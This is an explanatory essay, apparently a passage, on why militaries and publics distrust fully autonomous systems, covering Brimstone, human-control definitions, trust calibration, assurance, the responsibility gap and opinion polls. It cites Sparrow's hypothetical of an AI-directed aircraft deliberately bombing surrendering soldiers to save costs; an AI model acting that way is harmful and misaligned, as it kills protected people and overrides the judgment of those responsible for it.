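# Distrust of fully autonomous systems: its causes, its effect on deployment, and the assurance offered against it

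## What autonomy, trust and assurance mean

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses and carries out actions in its task without further human input. Examples include driverless taxis, some missiles, and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out long tasks on a computer. Armed forces, companies and the public often refuse to let such machines run without human control, even where the machines perform well. Psychologists and engineers study this refusal mostly as a matter of trust in automation. Engineers and regulators have also developed methods, called assurance, for giving people good grounds to be confident in a machine. Writers on these subjects use the same few words in different senses, which causes much of the disagreement about the evidence.

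Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, is a well-documented case. The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted a weapon that could find enemy tanks after launch from a fast jet, without anyone holding a laser on the target until impact. Brimstone does this with a radar in its nose. It entered service in March 2005 and, according to Army Technology, reached full operational capability that December after highly successful trials. But the rules of engagement for the wars Britain was then fighting impeded its use. *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, published by Defense Media Network, explains that those rules required a person to watch each engagement until impact, because civilians and fighters were mixed together and a school bus full of children has much the same radar signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. In 2008 the RAF obtained urgent funding for a new seeker with what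 FlightGlobal described as a "man-in-the-loop" function. Engineers added a laser seeker to the nose and kept the radar.

Three years later the RAF used the radar. In September 2011 NATO located a large concentration of armoured vehicles in Libya, and Tornado jets fired about two dozen Brimstones in a salvo, with radar guiding each missile to a separate target. The British government's news release, *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011), describes this as the first use of the technique in action and reports that seven or eight vehicles were seen on fire. The main difference from the earlier war, in which the RAF had kept this function switched off, was the ground the missiles flew over.

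### Autonomy as delegation

It is therefore more informative to ask which functions people hand over to Brimstone, for how long and in what conditions, than to ask whether it is autonomous. A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists the settings that limit the missile's task: the target position, the points at which the search starts and stops, self-destruction and the mode of attack. Within those limits, the missile detects and classifies targets itself for the length of one flight.

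Discussions of control usually sort systems by the human's role. With a person in the loop, the machine cannot act until someone approves each action. With a person on the loop, the machine acts by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. With people out of the loop, the system is fully autonomous, meaning that once it is running, nobody approves its actions, supervises them or otherwise takes part.

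Whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop depends on users' choices as well as on engineering. The Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself, and the firm has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the operator in the loop.

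The usual reference point for weapons is the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House ordered its revision in June 2026, as US Senator Gallego (2026) noted in a letter of concern. The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons whose operators can halt an attack, so a weapon can be autonomous in the Pentagon's sense without being fully autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to the human in the loop, operator-supervised ones to the human on the loop, and weapons that need no further intervention to the human out of the loop.

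The match is only approximate. Under the directive, a "fire and forget" missile can count as semi-autonomous, and so as having a human in the loop, if crews use it in a way that makes it likely to meet only the targets they selected. The British rules were stricter about what "in the loop" meant. They required someone to watch until impact, so Brimstone's radar mode did not qualify. By the American definition, the Libyan salvo was arguably semi-autonomous, because a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, whereas a model of tank is not. Delay between target selection and attack makes classification harder still. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by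 one or whether the operator's choice of target no longer applies.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, has a separate scale for road vehicles. At levels 0 to 2, a human driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the system drives in set conditions, but a person must take over when the system alerts them. At level 4, the system drives and handles its own failures, but only in certain places and weather. At level 5, it would do so anywhere a person could drive.

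A decision-support system recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person, and the definitions above do not clearly cover it. Scale AI, for instance, has proposed agents that would draw up courses of action for commanders, and Just Security finds it unclear how they would fit into the Pentagon's categories. A commander who approves every recommendation within seconds is formally in the loop, but the software has in effect made the decision.

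### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust is willingness to depend on a system because one believes it will perform as expected. Reliance is using the system or following its output, whether or not one trusts it. Acceptance is a decision by a person, an organisation or the public to allow a system to be used.

Trust, reliance and approval can each occur without the other two. A drone pilot may fully trust an automatic landing system that her air force has not cleared and that she never uses. An office worker with a deadline may rely on an AI agent for a report even though his employer forbids it and he doubts its work. An officer may approve a system that he distrusts and never uses, perhaps because a rival army has one. These examples are invented, but researchers have found real officers who approve systems they distrust.

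The standard account of how trust and reliance connect comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by two engineers, Lee and See, that draws on research about trust between people as well as trust in machines. They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They would class "willingness" as an intention, and they warn that defining trust as an intention or a behaviour confuses it with other influences such as workload and self-confidence. The broader definition given above is closer to the one they report as the most widely accepted. On either definition, trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but not have the time to engage it.

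Lee and See also give three bases for trust. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, reliability and ability to achieve the operator's goals. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people use it as intended. Brimstone shows why a good record may not be enough. Its performance in trials was excellent, but its process, classification by radar return, could not distinguish a bus from a pickup truck. Its purpose was to destroy massed armour, a scenario FlightGlobal called "far removed" from counter-insurgency in Afghanistan and Iraq. In the Libyan desert, all three bases again supported trust in the missile.

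The distinction matters to anyone trying to win trust by showing that a machine is reliable. Research that Lee and See review suggests that trust with only one basis is fragile, and that procedures meant to demonstrate reliability may fail to produce trust if people are really concerned about values and motives. Most of that research is about managers, colleagues and couples, and Lee and See discuss the difficulty of applying it to machines. It suggests, but does not prove, that test results will not persuade everyone.

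### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them leads to disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation.

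Two narrower terms describe errors in how people respond to particular outputs. Automation bias is following a machine's output when it is wrong and the person could have noticed the error. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even though it is right, or more accurate than the alternative. A refusal is not by itself evidence of aversion, since the commanders who would not use Brimstone's radar among civilians judged it correctly, on the account above.

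A trusting disposition also does not necessarily lead to misuse. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. One possible explanation, suggested for further study, is that trusting people adjust better to what a system can and cannot do.

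An example with invented numbers shows how much such adjustment can help. Suppose a system identifies objects correctly 95% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in fog. A human operator is right 85% of the time in both, and clear weather and fog are equally common.

| Operator's policy | Clear weather | Fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely on the system | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
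| Never rely on it | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Rely on it in clear weather only | 95% | 85% | 90% |

An operator who knew only the system's average, 82.5%, would sensibly refuse to use it, and would give up five percentage points by doing so. The operator's belief about the system would be accurate but too coarse. To reach 90%, the operator needs what Lee and See call specificity, meaning trust that reflects differences between a system's functions, or changes in its abilities from one moment to the next.

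The operator's judgment also has to be reasonably good. If she misjudges the weather every time, and so relies on the system only in fog, the overall score falls to 77.5%. If she judges it correctly in a share *q* of cases, in clear weather and fog alike, the score is 77.5 + 12.5*q*, which passes 85 only when *q* exceeds 0.6. Below that, she would do better by never relying on the system. The calculation also counts all errors as equal, whereas any commander would consider striking a school bus worse than missing a tank.

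### Assurance

Assurance is the evidence and procedures that justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably. The Department of Defense directive, for example, requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts and completes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. Current American policy also uses the word more broadly. In Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary of the White House's plans for military AI, assurance means both AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and contracts that stop vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval. These contracts protect the buyer against the seller and have little to do with whether the machine makes mistakes.

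One technical form of assurance is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument applies only to that use, so a sound case for firing Brimstone missiles by radar at a tank column would not cover a road with buses on it. Another form is runtime assurance, which adds a simple, thoroughly checked monitor to a complex controller that engineers cannot check in the same way. The monitor takes over when the controller nears a safety limit, as when a drone's backup autopilot turns it away from the edge of its permitted area.

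Meaningful human control requires that people keep enough understanding of a system, and enough power over it, to answer for what it does. Just Security points out that the phrase has no agreed definition, and neither does the Pentagon's preferred wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Still, the requirement concerns responsibility, so a low error rate alone cannot satisfy it.

### What each kind of evidence measures

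Surveys record stated attitudes, often towards systems that the respondents have never used. Survey experiments give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a system and compare their answers. They can identify what causes approval to rise or fall, but they still measure stated attitudes. Reliance experiments give people a task and a machine's advice, and count how often they follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. These experiments measure behaviour, but usually with little at stake.

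Records from the field show how people behave when mistakes have serious consequences. They are harder to interpret, because people may rely on a system only for lack of an alternative, and there is seldom a comparable group without it. Accident reports reconstruct one chain of events in detail but do not show how often such events occur. Rules, contracts and purchases are evidence that organisations accept a system, but their reasons may include law, cost and politics as well as trust. The RAF's 2008 decision, for example, shows what the service was prepared to permit, but not what the Tornado crews thought of the radar.

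## Why a decision-maker may refuse a machine that performs well

The RAF refused to use Brimstone's radar among civilians because the radar was not good enough for that job. Refusing a machine that does its job well is harder to explain. Philosophers, officers and engineers give some reasons that concern the limits of testing, which a better machine or a better test might resolve. Their other reasons concern responsibility, morality, careers and fear, and these could remain even if the machine passed every test.

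### What the Pentagon's advisers meant by trust

The Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, has studied the problem twice. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, found that the armed forces made too little use of functions that already worked, such as automated take-off and landing, path planning, and automatic return to base when communications fail. The report attributed this partly to poor design, uncoordinated research, and the rush to send unmanned systems to war, which meant that troops often first learned to use them in combat. It also cited a lack of trust, meaning that operators and commanders were not confident that a system's autonomous functions would "operate as intended in all situations".

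Human colleagues don't meet that standard either. The task force thought misperception was part of the problem, because the word "autonomy" made some military leaders picture computers acting uncontrolled. In its view, people supervised every such system at some level, and the software limited what the computer could do.

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) called trust "core" to wider adoption and included designers, testers, lawmakers and the public among those whose trust matters. It also distinguished trust from trustworthiness, a property of the system that consists of competence, reliability and integrity. According to the study, decision-makers need to be confident before deploying a system that it will perform effectively and that its use will not lead to unintended "high-regret" consequences, such as the killing of friendly troops. A good average record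 supports confidence in effectiveness but is weak evidence about rare disasters.

Most of the barriers to trust the study lists have little to do with average accuracy. A machine may sense and reason differently from its human teammates, fail to detect that it has left the conditions its designers assumed, or give people no way to predict, redirect or audit it. Its goal may also differ from its crew's, as in some airliner accidents of the 1990s, when pilots were trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was acting to abort the landing. In Lee and See's terms, the 2012 task force focused mostly on performance, and the 2016 study added process and purpose. Both relied on briefings and reviews and did not measure what soldiers believed.

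### Conditions that nobody tested

A machine's test record covers only the conditions in the tests, and war produces others. If nobody can infer from the tests how the machine will behave in those other conditions, its record, however good, does not justify deploying it in them.

Engineers can often extrapolate from tests of an ordinary machine because they understand its mechanism. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explained why this is harder with machines that learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. Its makers can feed it test patterns and watch the output, but Matthias held that they cannot inspect the stored information or, more importantly, see what is missing from it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) still describes many AI-enabled weapons as black boxes. Machines that keep learning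 in service pose a further difficulty. Matthias's example is the lift system of a ninety-storey tower, which must adapt when a week-long conference fills the 34th floor and adapt again when the conference ends. The system learns by trial and error, so it will make errors even if it is well built.

An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for conditions in which the machine fails, so the conditions of use in war are not a random sample of possible conditions. The Defense Science Board noted in 2016 that companies, by contrast, can often simplify the surroundings in which their machines work and rarely face anyone intent on defeating them.

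One unexpected action can keep a machine out of use despite extensive engineering. In June 2007 the US Army sent three armed ground robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq at a reported $200,000 each. As far as Sharkey (2012) could tell, the army never used them in action. One explanation, from the army's executive officer for ground forces, was that when a SWORDS was first switched on, its gun began to move when it should not have. Sharkey reports at least one other explanation, so the case is only suggestive.

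*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* answers the argument by proposing that a weapon's reliability be judged for a particular task and a particular user, rather than in general. The RAF came to use Brimstone's radar in Libya on this basis. The approach works well for a missile with a fixed search area and a few minutes of flight. It helps less with a robot that must patrol a city, because the robot would face too many tasks to test.

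A commander has a lifetime's experience of how people fail, and can make a fair guess about how a good sergeant will cope with untested conditions. A machine's competence at one task is weaker evidence of how it will perform at similar tasks if it reasons differently from a person, as the board warned it may.

### Who answers for the harm

Even a commander who accepts a machine's error rate may want to know who will answer for the errors. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. An operating manual transfers control from maker to user by stating what the device will do. A user who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

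Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from video which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no such command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's action to bear responsibility for it. He thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, so societies would have to face the gap.

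The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew the opposite conclusion for weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the direction of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Reduced to its bones, the argument runs:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
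2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, others cannot justly hold its programmers, the officer who sent it or the machine itself responsible.
3. Therefore it is wrong to fight with such a weapon.

Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for killing in war because this is the least respect we owe an enemy. In his view, killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Some accidents in war are nobody's fault, so he requires only that someone can typically be held responsible for the deaths a weapon causes.

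Sparrow spends most of the paper ruling out those who might be held responsible. Programmers may have disclosed the risk, and they no more control a machine that has learned from experience than parents control their grown children. If the machine really chooses its own targets, punishing the officer means punishing him for a choice that someone, or something, else made. Armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but a shell does not choose its target. Punishing the machine would require that it could suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy, and no foreseeable weapon could. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to answer for what they do. An army that uses the weapons anyway wrongs either its victims or its own officer.

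Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This partly answers the complaint of unfairness, because that person has volunteered. It is less clear that it gives the relatives what they are owed, since a volunteer can accept punishment for the machine's decision but cannot explain why the machine made it.

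*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument presupposes something incoherent. One could argue that if a machine makes a real decision when it "chooses", it seems odd to deny that it is responsible, and that if it only carries out what people built into it, those people remain responsible. Sparrow uses child soldiers as evidence that there is a middle ground between these cases, and the dispute is over whether a machine could ever occupy it.

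Present weapons probably do not take the decision to kill away from people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants, probably the first such deaths. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Anyone who launches a weapon this way has decided to kill. Interviewed for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow was unsure whether a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians was fully autonomous. It homed in on propane tanks, but people had chosen that kind of target, chosen the petrol station and launched the drone. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, accordingly urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement, instead of focusing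 on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on.

A more ordinary gap in responsibility does not depend on whether machines make choices. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, argues that responsibility spreads out among designers, operators and policymakers until no one clearly has it, and proposes giving named people accountable roles. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) concedes that human warfare already has such gaps, but denies that anyone should accept them as inevitable. This version of the problem is administrative, and armies could do a good deal about it without changing the machine.

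### Whether a machine should decide to kill

Some critics would refuse an autonomous weapon even if it identified lawful targets without error and a general had agreed to answer for everything it did. They hold that a decision to kill is acceptable only if whoever makes it understands what it means to take a life and acts for the right reasons, and that a machine can do neither.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* attributes an argument of this kind to Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, and says it supports "pro tanto" impermissibility, meaning that there is a moral reason against the weapon which other reasons may outweigh. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and a machine would kill five, someone with a pro tanto objection can weigh the five lives saved against the wrong of delegating the decision, while someone with an absolute objection has to reject the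 machine and accept the five extra deaths.

According to Schieman, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots need not be perfect, only better than soldiers, and cites a US Army survey that found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture among troops back from Iraq. Heller (2023) similarly complains that most critics of such robots assume a soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally, though few real soldiers under fire fit that description.

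*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that its authors know of no critic who relies on soldiers being good. For these critics, it matters that the machine is not human, even though humans are far from ideal. *Crimes of Dispassion* finds a reason for unease about killing without passion in history, where systematic violence has been a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. That history suggests that taking anger and fear out of killing does not necessarily make it more humane.

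Heller's point is strong against the claim that machines will never obey the laws of war as well as people do, because people often obey them poorly. It is weaker against the claim that a person is owed a human decision about his death, which does not depend on how well humans usually decide. Critics who make this second claim have trouble with simpler weapons. Sparrow told Jacobin that a modern anti-tank mine can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and that some mines count vehicles and explode when the whole column is in the minefield. He still found it hard to get too worried about them, but the crews inside the tanks die without a human decision about them in particular. Anyone who objects absolutely to killing without such a decision has to explain why these mines are tolerable. The likeliest explanation is that people chose the place and the kind of target, which would also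 excuse many autonomous weapons.

### Liability and blame

A decision-maker with no moral objection to a machine may still refuse it out of self-protection. Matthias describes a traditional division of responsibility in which makers are liable for defects and users are responsible for what happens when the machine works as specified. A maker who lists the machine's known failures therefore passes responsibility for them to the buyer. Insurance and indemnities can relieve the buyer of the financial liability, but they cannot undo the damage to the decision-maker's career.

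The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p_m be the accident rate with the machine and p_h the rate with people. L is the harm an accident does, and B_m and B_h are the blame that falls on the decision-maker after an accident with a machine or with people. A decision-maker who minds both harm and blame will deploy the machine only if

p_m(L + B_m) < p_h(L + B_h)

Suppose that the machine has one accident per 10,000 missions and people have two. Set L at 1, B_m at 3 and B_h at 0.5. The expected loss, including blame, per 10,000 missions is 1 × (1 + 3) = 4 with the machine and 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3 with people. The decision-maker therefore refuses the machine, even though it would halve accidents. At these levels of blame, the decision-maker would approve the machine only if it had fewer than 0.75 accidents per 10,000 missions, a reduction of more than 62.5% from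 the human rate.

The fault lies in the incentives, since everyone in the model is rational and judges the machine correctly. Lowering B_m below 2 would change the decision without any change to the machine. Experiments are needed to establish whether people really do blame the users of machines more heavily.

Too much blame leads commanders to refuse good machines, but the responsibility gap could lead them to accept bad ones. If a commander can disown a machine's actions, as Champagne and Tonkens take Sparrow to fear, B_m falls towards zero. With B_m at 0 and the other numbers unchanged, the commander would accept any machine with fewer than three accidents per 10,000 missions, including some that are worse than people.

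The same calculation can include doubts about testing. Suppose blame is equal at 0.5 and the commander sees a 12% chance that real conditions would raise the machine's accident rate from 1 to 10. The expected rate is then 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 10 = 2.08, slightly worse than people, so refusal makes sense even for someone who doesn't care about blame.

### Careers, skills and the feeling of control

The people who decide whether to adopt a machine have usually risen by mastering the work it would take over. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Rosen argued that peacetime innovation in armed forces depends on senior officers who create a path to promotion for younger officers skilled in the new way of fighting. If he is right, a service that doesn't promote a machine's advocates may not adopt it, even if its test results are excellent.

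The American record fits this only in part. The Defense Science Board counted more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft in 2016, 40% of all the Pentagon's aircraft, and in 2012 it praised troops' ingenuity in adapting unmanned systems to combat. But these systems had not eliminated many jobs. The board's 2012 task force complained that they needed more staff and training, to an extent it called unsustainable, so their spread is weak evidence of how a service treats a machine that replaces its people.

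Protecting old skills can also be prudent, since someone has to take over when a machine fails, but skilled staff are of little use if they are only there to watch. The 2016 study describes it as well documented that people occupied with another task are unable to take control suddenly and diagnose a complex problem.

Decision-makers may also refuse a machine out of fear rather than self-interest. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, cite the risk expert David Ropeik's list of thirteen factors that make people more afraid of a risk. They find that eight apply to advanced AI, including lack of control, novelty, uncertainty and the potential for catastrophe. None of these factors measures how likely harm is, so a machine can feel more dangerous than a person even when it is safer.

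People have a practical reason to want control over a machine, because a working stop button lets them end a failure early and so reduces the harm. A dummy button that everyone believed was real would provide the same comfort but no protection. Refusing a machine that nobody can stop is reasonable to the extent that stopping it would help, which depends on whether a person could notice the failure and act in time.

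### "Should not" and "cannot"

Hill and Gerras think much of the resistance to military AI comes from people who do not want machines to make life-and-death decisions and so persuade themselves that machines will never make them well. The two professors call the moral argument for this reluctance compelling, but it is not evidence about what the technology can do. Humans tire, forget and get emotional. Future battles may also move too fast for a person to approve each step, and rivals such as Russia and China may not share American scruples. Hill and Gerras want realistic tests in which AI systems try to beat the best human experts, and would accept that machines cannot do so only after repeated good-faith attempts had failed.

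The distinction is logically sound, and it applies in both directions. If a machine beats every human expert, that shows only that it can do the job. Hill and Gerras go further, saying that moral concerns should not limit development, partly because such concerns have a dismal record of stopping terrible weapons. But the fact that objectors usually lose doesn't show that they are wrong.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, makes a soldier's case for human judgment by describing his own mistake in a mountain firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

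Ramos grants that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But he objects to letting them decide in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers read intent and context, while a computer only matches patterns, and he thinks more data and computing power will not remove that difference.

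This is a "cannot" claim of the kind Hill and Gerras want to test, and the firefight does not establish it. An experienced leader with good information judged wrongly, which illustrates their point about human limits. The episode does not show that a machine would have done better, since every report supported the same conclusion and a machine given those reports might have fired too. It does clearly show a man taking responsibility within moments of a mistake. That is a "should not" argument, because it supports keeping a person in charge even if machines learn to judge a crouching child correctly.

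### What better performance would change

Testing the machine in more varied conditions or narrowing its task reduces the uncertainty about untested conditions, but better scores in the same tests do not. In the blame model, any fixed amount of blame per accident stops causing a refusal once accidents are rare enough. At 0.7 accidents per 10,000 missions, the machine's cost falls to 2.8 and the decision-maker accepts it. But blame may increase if rarer accidents attract more attention, and a rise in B_m from 3 to 3.3 would be enough for the decision-maker to refuse the machine again.

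Fewer wrongful deaths mean fewer deaths for which someone must answer. But Sparrow's condition that someone be responsible applies to the deaths of enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and even a perfectly lawful machine would kill soldiers. If the machine improves by learning more for itself, the responsibility gap he describes widens. Saving enough lives would outweigh a pro tanto moral objection, but no number of lives saved would outweigh an absolute one.

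Novelty and uncertainty fade as a machine builds up a record, which should ease some of the fear, but a good record does not give anyone control over the machine. The threat to careers grows as the machine performs better, because only a machine that performs well will replace people.

Several of these reasons are usually present at once, and what a machine is used for helps to separate them. Automated landing is not designed to kill, so moral objections to machine killing cannot explain why American forces were neglecting it in 2012. Poor design, hurried training, mistrust of the software and pilots' attachment to flying are more likely explanations, and an army could work on all of them without settling whether a machine may take a life.

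## What the public, soldiers and managers say in surveys

Surveys show how widely people reject autonomous machines, but the answers vary a good deal with the wording of the question and poorly predict what people will actually use. Most people first consider the question when they are polled, while the philosophers and generals who object to these machines have usually thought about them for years.

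### The public on autonomous weapons

The polling company Ipsos has run three international surveys on autonomous weapons. Opposition was 56% in January 2017, 61% in late 2018 and 62% in December 2020, while support fell from 24% to 22% and then 21%. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, commissioned the 2018 and 2020 surveys. According to Ipsos' 2019 news release, respondents in the 2018 survey read that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of weapons capable of "independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", unlike current drones, where humans select and attack the targets. They were then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. The description is accurate, but the comparison with drones draws attention to the lack of human involvement, and respondents were not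 told how well the weapons work, what they attack or whether the enemy has them.

The set of countries Ipsos surveyed changed between surveys, which may explain some of the rise after 2017. Ipsos also recruits from online panels, not at random. According to Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, only 18 of the 28 national samples in 2020 represented the general population, while the other ten represented people who were richer and better connected than their compatriots.

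In 2018 Ipsos questioned 18,795 adults, about 500 or 1,000 in each country, and 11,429 of them (61%) opposed autonomous weapons. That figure is a share of respondents and is not adjusted for population, so Hungary counted for nearly as much as India. In Hungary 74% were opposed, while in India 50% supported the weapons and 37% opposed them. Israelis split evenly, at 41% each. If India and China (60% opposed) were given equal weight, as their populations would roughly justify, opposition across the two would be about 49%. It is safer to say that opponents outnumbered supporters in nearly every country polled than that three in five of the world's adults are opposed.

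Ipsos asked opponents of autonomous weapons to choose their concerns from a list, and they could choose more than one. In 2018, 66% agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 54% that they would be unaccountable and 45% that they would be subject to technical failures. Only 21% thought they would be illegal, and 10% too expensive. The top three come to about 40%, 33% and 27% of everyone polled, so about two in five respondents chose a reason that no improvement in the machine would remove. But people who chose that reason from a list may not object absolutely, and many of them must also have chosen technical failure, which better engineering could reduce. The surveys did not ask supporters or the undecided for their reasons, which *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) criticises as a limitation.

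Americans' support for developing autonomous weapons depends partly on whether other countries have developed them first. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with keeping America ahead in AI, asked about the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% opposed development and 39% supported it. When the question supposed that other nations had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. At least 14% of respondents would therefore support the weapons only on that condition, which has no bearing on the weapons' accuracy or morality.

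The two polls also found opposite age patterns. In the Ipsos survey of 2020, opposition was 54% among people aged 18 to 35 and 68% among those aged 50 to 64. In the Gallup poll, older Americans were more likely than younger ones to support the weapons. Americans may differ from people in other countries. The phrases "killing without human intervention" and "the US developing weapons" may also bring different things to mind, and older people may be more wary of machines but also more favourable to their own armed forces.

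In February 2026 the issue made the news in the United States because the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 25 February the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. 75% said that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. At least 54% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, although the first expresses a principle and the second is a judgment about present technology. Some of them may hold two separate objections, while others may agree with any cautious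 statement out of general unease.

The same poll asked respondents to choose among policies on AI-controlled weapons. Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy them, 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even research. In response to another question, 71% agreed that the country should still research and develop the weapons, to understand them and to defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them. That is close to the 70% who supported research in the first question, with or without deployment. Since 62% also rejected deployment in that question, both a campaigner for a ban and a weapons maker could accurately cite the poll in their favor.

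Less than two weeks later, from 6 to 8 March, Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. A supervisor on the loop could satisfy this demand. The February poll's demand was stricter, because a human who always makes the final decision has to be in the loop. Anyone who holds the stricter view should also accept the weaker one, yet agreement with the weaker one was four points lower. The gap is small and the samples were different, but it suggests that most respondents were expressing a general wish for human control rather than choosing between forms of it.

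| Poll of Americans | Sponsor or partner | What respondents judged | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2018 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Use in war | 24% | 52% |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Special Competitive Studies Project | Development by the US | 39% | 48% |
| The same poll | The same | Development by the US if other nations go first | 53% | 32% |
| Morning Consult, February 2026 | Information Technology and Innovation Foundation | Development and deployment | 21% | 62% |

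Sponsors probably influence these results mostly through the questions they choose. A group that wants a ban has reason to ask about machines that kill, and one that worries about Chinese competition has reason to ask about rivals. When two sponsors with different aims both asked about human control, they got similar results, 79% and 75%. The polls also differ in date and in the share of people with no opinion (about 24% of Americans in the Ipsos survey and 13% in Gallup's), so nobody can isolate the sponsor's effect from the table. Emotive wording can also affect results. Galliott and Wyatt note that Charli Carpenter's 2013 study, the first of American opinion, found more than half opposed but used leading and highly emotive terms.

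### Where the unease lies

A poll about "killer robots" cannot show whether people dislike the killing, the autonomy or AI itself. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, tried to separate these. In January 2026 Ipsos questioned 1,000 people for them in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey belonged to a regular study by the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, not at all appropriate, to 7, completely appropriate:

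- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes during combat
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying potential targets for future air strikes
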